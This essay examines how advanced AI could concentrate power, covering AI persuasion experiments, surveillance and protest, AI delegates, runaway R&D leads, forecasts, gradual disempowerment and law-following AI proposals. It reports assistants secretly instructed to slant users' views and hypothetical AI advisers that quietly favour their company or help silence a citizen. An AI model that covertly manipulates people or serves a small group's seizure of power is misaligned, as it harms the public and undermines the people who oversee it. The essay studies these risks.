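Whole countries can depend on a foreign supplier too. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Leicht assumes that AI keeps improving, that American developers collect most of the gains, and that power goes to those who use the best AI. Leicht argues that, on these assumptions, the people with most to fear live in the 193 countries without a leading AI developer to tax and regulate. Americans who lost their jobs could still vote for a government with power over the developers,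 while Kenyans or Belgians could not.

American suppliers have several reasons to serve Americans first, including fear of distillation, fear of misuse and a possible shortage of computing power. When Anthropic offered early use of its Mythos model in April 2026, it initially included no company or government outside the United States. The US government then intervened when Anthropic wanted to expand access. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start. Leicht expects such delays to matter most in contests such as hacking and financial trading, where how good an AI needs to be depends on how good the opponent's AI is.

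A country might respond by building its own AI industry and keeping American products out. Leicht thinks this would backfire. Firms using weaker AI would make more expensive goods, so they would need protection too, and trade barriers would spread through the economy. South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries and later competed abroad, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. Europe's ageing economies would be trying to catch up with rivals that were pulling further ahead. People on this "permanent periphery" might live better than they do now, but their countries would have little to offer the AI powers and no influence over them.

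Leicht proposes that countries make themselves needed. They could offer land, electricity and political support for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the AI. The Netherlands could defend its lead in chip-making machines, and South Korea its lead in memory chips. Leicht accepts that this means deep dependence and that no such position is permanent. The leverage would also belong mainly to governments and a few firms, so a Dutch cleaner, for example, would gain little bargaining power of her own.

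Emigrants might find it easier to settle in the periphery than in an AI power, a possibility Leicht does not discuss. A country where people still did most of the work would have a reason to welcome more workers. Emigrants would not be secure there, though, since a stronger country could press the host country to send critics back.

### Doing without

Cheap AI and energy could make leaving easier. Small countries might compete for residents by offering safety and low taxes, which would cost them little if machines provided most services. People could run their own AI at home, and a village with solar panels and robots might grow its food and run its clinic without outside help.

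The AI that people can run at home is improving quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the best AI within a year. Stanger calls the 120-billion-parameter model that a new home chip can run close to the frontier, which is generous. OpenAI's open model of about that size, released in August 2025, scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro the following April. Bigger models are hard to run at home. ModemGuides (2026) calculates that a trillion-parameter model needs more than 350 gigabytes of memory, and memory has become much more expensive.

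People can do without a company's chatbot far more easily than they can do without banks, permits and courts. Ana, the baker whom a minister and an AI supplier were trying to silence, could use an AI model running at home to draft a complaint without either of them knowing, but the court's filing agent could still refuse to accept it.

Communities can pool their resources. Stanger estimates that a national network of AI systems run by American libraries and other local institutions would cost $50–75 billion over five years. The estimated final cost of Colossus 2 alone falls within that range. But a community still needs spare parts, land and somebody to protect it. The Amish, who number about 400,000 in North America, live with little modern technology under laws that accommodate them. Congress exempted many of them from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents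 take their children out of school after eighth grade. They depend on the state to respect those exemptions and their ownership of their land.

The companies that make the best AI still depend on the public for revenue. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026, and much of it comes from customers who could leave. A controlling group that lived off automated mines and factories would lose little if people stopped paying it. If its annual income were $1 trillion and a million people each stopped paying it $200 a year, it would lose $200 million, or 0.02% of its income.

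It would care more if the people who left built a rival AI or occupied land it wanted. But it could deal with either by cutting off their chip supply or sending in its machines, without offering better terms to those who stayed.

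## Could people still speak out, organise and vote to any effect?

People who can't leave can still try to change what the powerful do. If a minister hid contamination in a town's water, for example, the residents would have to learn about it, find neighbours who were also angry, and do something the minister could not ignore. AI could help or hinder them at each step.

### Can AI change what people believe?

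A resident who asks an AI model whether the water is safe relies on the company that trained the model. If the company wanted to protect the minister responsible for the water, it could try to make the model argue that the water was safe.

Models can be good at this kind of argument. In the largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with AI models, most of which argued for one side of a political issue. A conversation of about nine minutes raised agreement with the model's side by an average of 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

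Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The team also made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose the best of at least 12 replies. A controlling group would therefore have rivals who could also use AI to persuade people, though it might have better models and reach more people.

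Voters' opinions of well-known candidates seem harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. Smithsonian Magazine reports that similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved voters' ratings of candidates by about ten points.

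Newer models can be more persuasive than campaign advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. One question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Chatbots increased the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words and could answer objections, so some of the difference may come from the time people spent on the subject.

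All these people had agreed to take part in a study and then discussed a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

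The secret arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The main obstacle to secret persuasion was finding a chance to bring up basic income. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and late in the study added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant's home page, but 40% of those with the secretly persuasive version never saw it mention basic income.

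A company that slipped political arguments into conversations about holidays and recipes would therefore probably achieve little, and its users might notice. But people who ask an AI adviser about politics raise the subject themselves. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant, which in some cases had been told to present social media favourably. Relative to the normal spread of opinion, this slant shifted views about five times as much as the eight weeks of secret arguments, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the two subjects differ, but it suggests that slanted information is more dangerous when someone has asked for it.

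People who detect the slant may resist it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased, so an AI company would have good reason to hide whose interests its adviser serves. It could also have the adviser leave things out. A resident who asked about the water and got a true but incomplete answer would have no false claim to dispute. None of these experiments measured how well such omissions work.

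### Finding out that other people agree

A resident who knows about the water may still keep quiet because she is afraid or thinks nobody else cares. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for when people hide what they want because they expect trouble if they show it. He used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. Each person who protested made it a little safer for the next, and governments that had looked secure fell within weeks.

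In a hypothetical town of 100 people, everyone wants the minister to resign. One will protest alone. Another will join once she sees one protester, a third once he sees two, and so on up to the most cautious, who will join once the other 99 are in the street. Everyone ends up protesting. But if the police detain the second person the night before, the third sees only one protester and stays at home, and so do the other 97. By arresting one person, the police have stopped the protest from spreading without changing anybody's opinion of the minister.

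Fear has a similar effect. If cameras made each person want one more companion before joining, nobody would go first. Protest would be harder to prevent in a real town than in this one, because several people may be willing to start and the police would have to find them all. Ordinary police seldom know who these people are, but AI that could read everyone's messages and follow their movements might make good guesses. The minister would then know more about people's real opinions than they had known about one another's.

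Chinese censors already seem to care more about whether people organise than about what people think. In 2013, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead to collective action.

The best evidence on whether AI surveillance prevents protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023). Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and searched about three million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI. Local police bought more of it in the three months after unrest.

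The police buy this technology where they expect trouble, so comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which affects how likely unrest is but which the police do not control. Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect on it in places where the police had already bought much more AI than usual (one standard deviation more), and half as much effect where they had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the AI made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

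Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers the following year, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This left fewer officers on the street who might refuse an order. Two years after winning a police contract that followed unrest, an AI company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, and it was three times as likely to start exporting. In later research, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had unrest.

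These effects are substantial but well short of total control, and Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is not the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end in 2020. In November 2022, after a fire in Urumqi killed ten people, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and many other cities protested against Covid lockdowns. Some held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. One of the world's most extensive surveillance systems did not stop the protests from spreading, but it later helped police use phone data to trace people who had been there. The government dropped most of its Covid controls within two weeks of the protests, though the cost of the lockdowns and the spread of the virus had also made them hard to maintain.

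### What if everyone had an AI representative?

The same technology could make ordinary people much more effective in politics. Andy Hall's *Building Political Superintelligence* compares AI to the printing press. Printing made information cheap, and AI could make it easy to find the right information, understand it and act on it. Hall, a political economist at Stanford, imagines everyone having a tireless AI delegate. A citizen's delegate could follow council and school-board meetings, point out decisions that affect her, claim benefits she never applied for, comment on proposed regulations and track what her representatives do between elections.

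Large companies already pay people to read planning documents and challenge bad decisions. A baker doesn't have time to read them, and she may not be able to afford a lawyer. If an AI could explain the rules and draft her complaint for a few dollars, she would be closer to the position of a company with a legal department. Politicians might behave better if they knew that many more people were watching. Hall cites research by Snyder and Strömberg on American newspapers, which found that where the press covered representatives more closely, people knew more about them and the representatives worked harder.

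AI also seems able to help people move from agreeing to acting. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 British adults talked to a chatbot. With some of them, it argued for a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or child poverty. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Signing took more than answering a survey question, because people had to give their name and email address on a separate website.

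Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Organisers often find that many people agree with them but few turn up. A tenants' group that could give every sympathetic neighbour a seven-minute conversation might become much larger. However, the researchers paid people to take part, signing a petition takes very little effort, and a government could use the same method to mobilise its own supporters.

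Voters could also use AI to examine candidates before a party chooses one. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes tools that gather public information and explain it at the level a voter needs, in dozens of languages. It acknowledges that language models confidently state falsehoods and can have political biases, and tries to limit both problems through the models' instructions.

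Hall has found similar faults. In Japan, AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but very little from established newspapers. In another experiment, Hall could reverse an AI's advice on shareholder votes by slightly rewording the proposals. When Hall asked a group of AI agents to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and got almost nothing else done.

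Engineers may be able to fix these faults. Ownership is a harder problem, because the company that runs a delegate can change its behaviour at any time. Hall asks what would happen if a user told their delegate to file a complaint against the company that made it. Hall wants technical guarantees that a delegate follows its user, and thinks better design can provide them. An open-weight model on a home computer would already avoid part of the problem, though it would be weaker than the company's best model. Hall advises Meta and two other technology businesses, and states that the essay is independent of that work.

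Participation can also lose influence when it takes little effort. An official who receives a thousand handwritten letters learns that a thousand people care enough to spend an evening writing. If an AI can write the letters in a second, the official learns much less. In 2017, the American telecoms regulator received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Officials had good reason to discount all the comments, including those from real people.

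AI delegates would therefore be most useful where the law requires someone to respond. If a family qualifies for a benefit, the agency has to pay it, no matter how little effort the application took. Officials may have to answer an argument made in a comment on a proposed regulation, but the decision is usually still theirs.

### Would votes still bind?

Ballot measures let voters decide an issue directly instead of leaving it to officials. In November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of the data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. They could decide what AI companies built nearby, though they had little influence over how the companies trained their models.

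Local votes on data centres have force because a data centre needs land and permits that local governments control. An official who ignored the result could face a lawsuit and lose the next election. But a company can build in another county, and a state or national government can take such decisions away from towns. National opinion is even easier to ignore between elections. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults thought that AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, but the United States has no national referendum in which they could vote to slow it down.

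Elections make politicians depend on voters even when nobody needs those voters' work. A retired miner's vote counts as much as a chip engineer's, and a candidate who wants to win has to care about both. This is the best reason to think that voice could survive the loss of economic leverage. But elections have this effect only if politicians who lose have to leave office, and they do not always leave willingly.

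When Slobodan Milošević refused to accept defeat in Yugoslavia's presidential election in September 2000, miners at Kolubara, who dug the coal for about half of Serbia's electricity, went on strike. On 5 October, hundreds of thousands of people protested in Belgrade, most of the police stood aside, and Milošević conceded the next day. In Belarus in August 2020, Alexander Lukashenko claimed 80% of the vote in an election his opponents said he had stolen. Enormous crowds protested and some factory workers went on strike, but the strikes faded, the security forces stayed loyal, Russia lent him money, and he remained in power.

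A stolen election solves the problem Kuran described, because millions of people learn at once that many others are angry. What happens next depends on whether the ruler can rule without their cooperation. Milošević needed the miners and the police. Lukashenko kept his police and had help from abroad. A ruler with automated mines and obedient security robots would be in a stronger position than either.

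Voters could also lose influence if their government became too weak to carry out their decisions. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) start from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that freedom depends on a balance between state and society. They consider how AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work could upset that balance. If governments gained most from such AI, they could watch everyone and automate the work of officials who now use their own judgement, which would move a country towards despotism. If the technology spread widely outside government, companies and other groups might become powerful enough to ignore the state.

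In the second case, people might vote for strict rules on AI companies and elect a government that wanted to enforce them but couldn't. Ordinary people could then have as little influence over the companies as people in a dictatorship have over the state. Buying AI would not necessarily make the government strong enough to enforce the rules. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax department whose software identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear process for following up the warnings.

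In her 80,000 Hours interview, Rose Hadshar describes a scenario in which Americans still vote but a few oligarchs make the important decisions. This could happen without a stolen election or a weak state. She suggests that control could begin with the choice of candidates. Small groups inside the parties would increasingly rely on biased AI systems from large technology companies to decide whom to nominate, and would end up with candidates who approved of the companies' actions. Voters could still choose freely between candidates who disagreed about the size of government payments, but those candidates would agree about who should control AI.

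American parties would find this difficult today, because voters choose most candidates in primary elections and an outsider can win one. The companies would have to influence which candidates attracted money and attention, or what voters learned about them. The persuasion experiments suggest that hidden messages in everyday conversations would not be enough, although advisers that voters consulted about the candidates might have more effect. Voters who were getting richer might also see little reason to look for an outsider. If officials counted every vote honestly, people would have no stolen election to protest.

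## How likely is control by so few, and would it last?

Voters, strikers and emigrants have a better chance against a controlling group that has rivals, because a rival might side with them or replace the group. In late 2026 the strongest AI companies compete with one another, and so do the United States and China. AI could end this rivalry if whoever is ahead can use it to get further ahead.

### How a small lead could grow

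AI systems now help build their successors. Amodei fears this could give the leader a "runaway advantage", because better AI would speed up the research that produces better AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company is six months ahead of another when its AI becomes able to do research, and that its progress then becomes ten times as fast. When the rival reaches the same point, it is still six months behind, but the gap between their systems has grown from six months' worth of progress at the old rate to five years' worth. If the leader then runs out of improvements to find, the rival will catch up within months. So the lead matters most if the leader uses it to gain a lasting advantage before then, such as by disabling the rival's systems or building weapons that nobody else can match.

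A country that fell behind might count on its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Amodei is not sure they would be enough, since powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or attack the satellites that detect a launch.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research organisation METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to estimate how much AI was already speeding up AI research there. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, so a six-month lead would equal about a year of progress at the earlier pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

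*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Competition gives companies a good reason for this secrecy, but the secrecy also stops the public from checking how far ahead any of them is.

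Several things keep rival AI developers close in capability. Employees change jobs and take ideas with them, as the former OpenAI executives who founded Anthropic did. A company can train its model on the answers of a competitor's model, and spies can steal a competitor's secrets. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if American companies soon build AI that outperforms the best human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. Competitors also share suppliers. Nvidia has a reason to keep selling chips to several AI companies, because a single winner could bargain down its prices.

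A shortage of chips slows the leader too, because AI researchers need computing power both to think and to run experiments, but it slows a rival with fewer chips more. Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and wants America to stop selling them to China, which he thinks is several years behind the United States in making the best chips in quantity. Stopping these sales might keep the most powerful AI away from an authoritarian government, but it would also help the leading American AI companies, including Amodei's own, pull further ahead.

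In 2026, researchers found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI was close enough to Anthropic for the Defense Department to turn to it instead. But a company could build a longer lead with models it kept to itself. China is also much further behind in chips than in models. That could matter more once AI does the research, because a country's chips would limit how many AI researchers it could run.

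### Would rivals protect everyone else?

Even if no AI power gets far ahead of the others, each could repress its own people, which Amodei compares to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He accepts that drones can stop drones and that good cyberdefence can stop hackers, but only if the defenders' AI is about as powerful as the attackers'. A rival government might have such AI, but ordinary people would not.

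The opposing view is that powerful people fighting one another look for popular allies. In 508 BC the Athenian aristocrat Cleisthenes was losing a struggle with another aristocrat, Isagoras, until he won over the common people. Isagoras called in Spartan troops, and the Athenians besieged them on the Acropolis until they gave up on the third day. Cleisthenes's reforms then gave ordinary citizens a much larger part in government. Political parties later extended the vote partly to win more supporters.

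Cleisthenes needed the people because they could fight, and political parties needed their votes. AI companies still have a reason to court the public, since elections help decide who regulates them. If armies no longer needed soldiers and elections no longer decided much, an ambitious minister would gain more from the support of a chip supplier than from that of a million citizens.

People may still benefit from rules that the powerful make to protect themselves from one another. In 1215 English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta mainly for their own benefit, but some of its clauses covered all free men. 80,000 Hours sees a similar reason for hope today, since most powerful people would lose if one small group took over. A senator, a general and the head of a rival company would each want independent courts, and ordinary people could use them too. But many English peasants were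 not legally free, so Magna Carta did little for them.

Rivalry abroad can also weaken people's influence at home. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Amodei and other industry leaders had called for a more moderate pace. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

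Fear of a foreign rival could end competition between AI developers at home. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government worries that China will overtake it and puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. One company supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. These systems quietly favour the company, and within a few years its executives and those of one other firm shape every major decision. Americans can no longer turn to a competing developer, even though the US still competes with other countries.

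### How soon, and how likely?

In their update of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will "likely arrive at some point in 2027", assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

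These dates are much earlier than the group's previous ones. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had barely changed. The forecaster who expected the fastest progress put a 50% chance on a superhuman researcher before 2029. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the move to earlier dates. The forecasters calculated from it that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

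A forecast that moved this far because of one assessment could move back if the next assessment is less dramatic. The group's earlier predictions were also too fast, though not wildly wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025. They later revised this estimate to about 75%. At that pace, a development they expected in 12 months would take 16.

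A larger panel expected a much longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR's assessment, and its milestone is broader than AI research.

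Small differences in wording can change such answers by decades. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human *tasks* by 2047, but gave the same chance to the automation of all human *occupations* only by 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

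None of these milestones is extreme power concentration. 80,000 Hours considers the probability of that "high enough to be very concerning" but far from guaranteed. A numerical estimate would have to combine the chances of several things:

- AI becomes able to replace most workers, officials and soldiers.
- A very small group controls it.
- The group uses it to rule without anyone else's agreement.
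- Nobody stops the group in time.

If each of these had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance that all of them happen would be about 6%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be about 41%. Reasonable people could defend either set of numbers, so a precise probability would reflect the forecaster's assumptions more than the world. Forecasts of AI progress help estimate only the first of these chances.

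### The sceptics

On the same day as the AI Futures Project's update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, predicted a slower transformation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to change society profoundly, but expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly. For example, AI might design a new drug in a day, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials to show that it was safe.

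They also question how close AI is to doing research by itself. Models have improved fastest on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and most of METR's evidence comes from such tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If this weakness persists, AI will speed up human researchers without replacing them, so their employers will still need them.

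The argument about institutions is less reassuring about power. A controlling group could use its best systems to write software, plan strategy or break into computers while hospitals, schools and the rest of society were still drawing up rules for using AI. Slow adoption by everyone else might widen the group's lead. But the group would still need factories, weapons and control of government offices, and institutions could slow its efforts to get them. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would help other people keep up.

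Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical about government without people. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they argue that even AI with general, human-level intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a ruler would still need officials, who could still refuse orders.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan distrusts the forecasts themselves. He argues that people who warn of godlike AI make themselves look indispensable, attract investment and draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as the constant monitoring of warehouse workers. He points out that since at least the mid-twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, which is always soon enough to justify spending money now but too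 far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to account.

This is a good reason to be careful with predictions from people who sell AI, but it does not show that the predictions are false. It also applies less to some forecasters, such as Lifland and colleagues, who have named a date only a year away and want companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, which would cost those companies money.

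O'Sullivan's account also gives a reason to worry about concentrated power even if superintelligence never comes. If voters and politicians believe that only a few companies can save humanity from an AI catastrophe, they may give those companies money and let them operate in secret and without regulation.

O'Sullivan uses the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to illustrate who holds power in these companies. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan emphasises Microsoft's money, but the offer threatened OpenAI largely because the company could not operate without its staff. If AI had been doing the employees' research, their threat to leave would have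 put much less pressure on the board.

### How unchecked rule has ended

Even rulers whom nobody could restrain have lost power in a few ways. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could eliminate some of these, making extreme concentration of power very hard to reverse.

Of the ways people could escape such control, revolt is probably the one AI would do most to block. Protests began in the Romanian city of Timișoara in December 1989. Less than a week later, the country's Communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fled as his army changed sides, which an army of obedient machines would not have done.

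Lack of money has also forced rulers to share power. In 1789 Louis XVI summoned France's Estates-General, an assembly that had not met since 1614, because he was nearly bankrupt and needed support for new taxes. A ruler whose machines produced his income would seldom need such support, although a long war or bad decisions could still ruin him.

Foreign armies have removed other rulers. Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles drove out Uganda's dictator, Idi Amin, in 1979. As 80,000 Hours points out, a group that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies. If rivals had AI of their own, they could still remove a ruler this way, but if the victor were also an AI-armed dictatorship, the people it freed might end up under its rule instead.

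Every human ruler dies, and some regimes end soon after. Francisco Franco, who ruled Spain for 36 years, said in 1969 that he had left everything "tied up, and well tied up". After he died in 1975, his chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, appointed a reforming prime minister, and Spain held free elections in 1977. 80,000 Hours suggests that a government run by AI could preserve a dead leader's values permanently. If AI systems ordered to protect Franco's regime had staffed Spain's ministries, they might have blocked the reforms.

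But the king could have changed those orders if he had inherited root-level access. To prevent this, Franco would have had to leave a system that nobody could alter after his death, even to correct his mistakes. Some rulers might do that, but others would prefer to trust an heir, as the Kim family has done in North Korea since 1994.

Insiders have usually posed the greatest danger to authoritarian rulers. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Government insiders, including soldiers, removed 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed only 32. AI could reduce the danger from insiders by exposing plotters earlier and letting a ruler rely on fewer generals. But as long as several people shared control of the AI, one of them might try to take sole control. Root-level access could also make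 a coup easier, because whoever seized it would immediately control ministries and weapons without having to persuade any officers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime has a 5% chance of ending each year, 3% from coups and 2% from everything else. It would have about an even chance of lasting 14 years. If AI removed every danger except coups, it would have about an even chance of lasting 23 years, only nine more. So a particular ruler might not last much longer than rulers do today.

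However, a coup inside the controlling group would not necessarily give anyone outside it more say. If each new ruler inherited the same machines, ordinary people could remain powerless through a long series of coups. At best, a ruler who felt completely secure might be less cruel to dissidents, though he would have no reason to listen to them. 80,000 Hours observes that autocrats repress people partly to stay in power, so one who could never lose it would have less reason to torture dissidents.

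### Would the controlling group stay in control?

The group might lose power to its own AI systems, even if none of them rebelled. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people at every level to hand decisions to AI. A company that insisted on close human oversight would make slower and worse decisions than a competitor that let AI choose its investments and suppliers, and would eventually lose its customers. Governments would face similar pressure. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could happen even if each AI system followed its designers' intentions, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

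They doubt that people could supervise so much work. If AI made 10,000 decisions a day for a company and its directors had time to examine 20, they would see 0.2%. The directors could ask another AI to choose which 20, but they would then depend on its judgement of what was important.

But people can delegate decisions without losing control. A prime minister who lets AI run the railways can take them back if she can tell that the service has got worse and still has people who know how to run trains. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think she might not have those people. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it, and employers stop paying for the training. After 20 years, she might still have the authority to switch off the AI but have nobody who could run the trains instead.

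In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti extends the argument about being needed to the people who own the machines. Workers lose their influence when machines do their jobs, and the owners lose theirs next because they contribute nothing to production either. Their wealth consists of legal claims that the state enforces. Governments today have a reason to respect property, because entrepreneurs and engineers would work less hard if they expected the state to take what they made, but obedient machines would keep working whoever owned them. Borretti expects that in a serious war the state would take the factories, and the owners would have no army to stop it.

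This is convincing about people who merely own shares, but less so about someone who can change how the machines behave. A chief executive who controls the updates to an army's AI might be able to disable its weapons if the government tried to seize his company. Borretti assumes that the state would never let a company have that kind of power. If that is right, a fortune in AI shares would offer little safety, and even most rich people would have reason to want checks on the state.

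In Borretti's last step, the rulers themselves lose control. People need sleep, know less than the AI and take longer to decide, so in a war the states that left the most decisions to machines would win. Presidents and generals would keep their titles, but they would choose from options the AI had written, and it would accurately predict their choices.

This last step depends on war or the threat of it. A president who expects an attack within minutes may have to let AI respond, while one with no serious rival has time to consult human advisers. Rivalry therefore makes it harder for one group to dominate the world, but it also gives every group a stronger reason to let machines decide.

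## What could keep those in control answerable to everyone else?

Proposed measures for keeping a controlling group answerable can be sorted by which lost check each would replace and whether the group could switch the measure off.

### Machines that refuse

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, developers could try to make it refuse some orders, as people in those jobs can. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that AI agents should have to obey the law, much as human employees do. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the proposal as saying that an agent should reject an illegal act even when it would serve the person the agent works for. A director who wants to burn down a competitor's warehouse now has to find an employee willing to commit a crime. The director would not need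 one with a loyal AI agent that had no legal duties of its own, which O'Keefe and his co-authors call an "AI henchman".

Such a rule might have protected Ana, the baker whom a minister and an AI supplier tried to silence. An agent that knew public bodies must give true reasons for their decisions could have refused to invent false ones about her. But an agent can recognise an illegal order only if it knows enough about the order's purpose, and the one that failed to find a date for her kitchen inspection might have seen nothing except a diary and a low priority score.

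The law also has gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that legal concepts such as intent are hard to apply to machines. More seriously, a controlling group may write the laws. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. An AI that obeyed every law the cabinet made would have reliably served the dictatorship.

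Anthropic tried to cover such cases in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, which describes how they should think and behave. Claude should regard itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and should refuse to help "even if the request comes from Anthropic". To judge legitimacy, it should ask whether those gaining power are doing so openly and through a fair process, and whether others can still contest that power. It is also free to value checks and balances that current law does not require. These instructions cover more than a duty to obey the law, but they rely on Claude's political judgement, and reasonable people often disagree about which uses of power are legitimate.

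OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, contains less about seizures of power. In the December 2025 version, the company promises not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Developers and users cannot override rules at the Model Spec's highest level of authority, called "root", but OpenAI can rewrite them.

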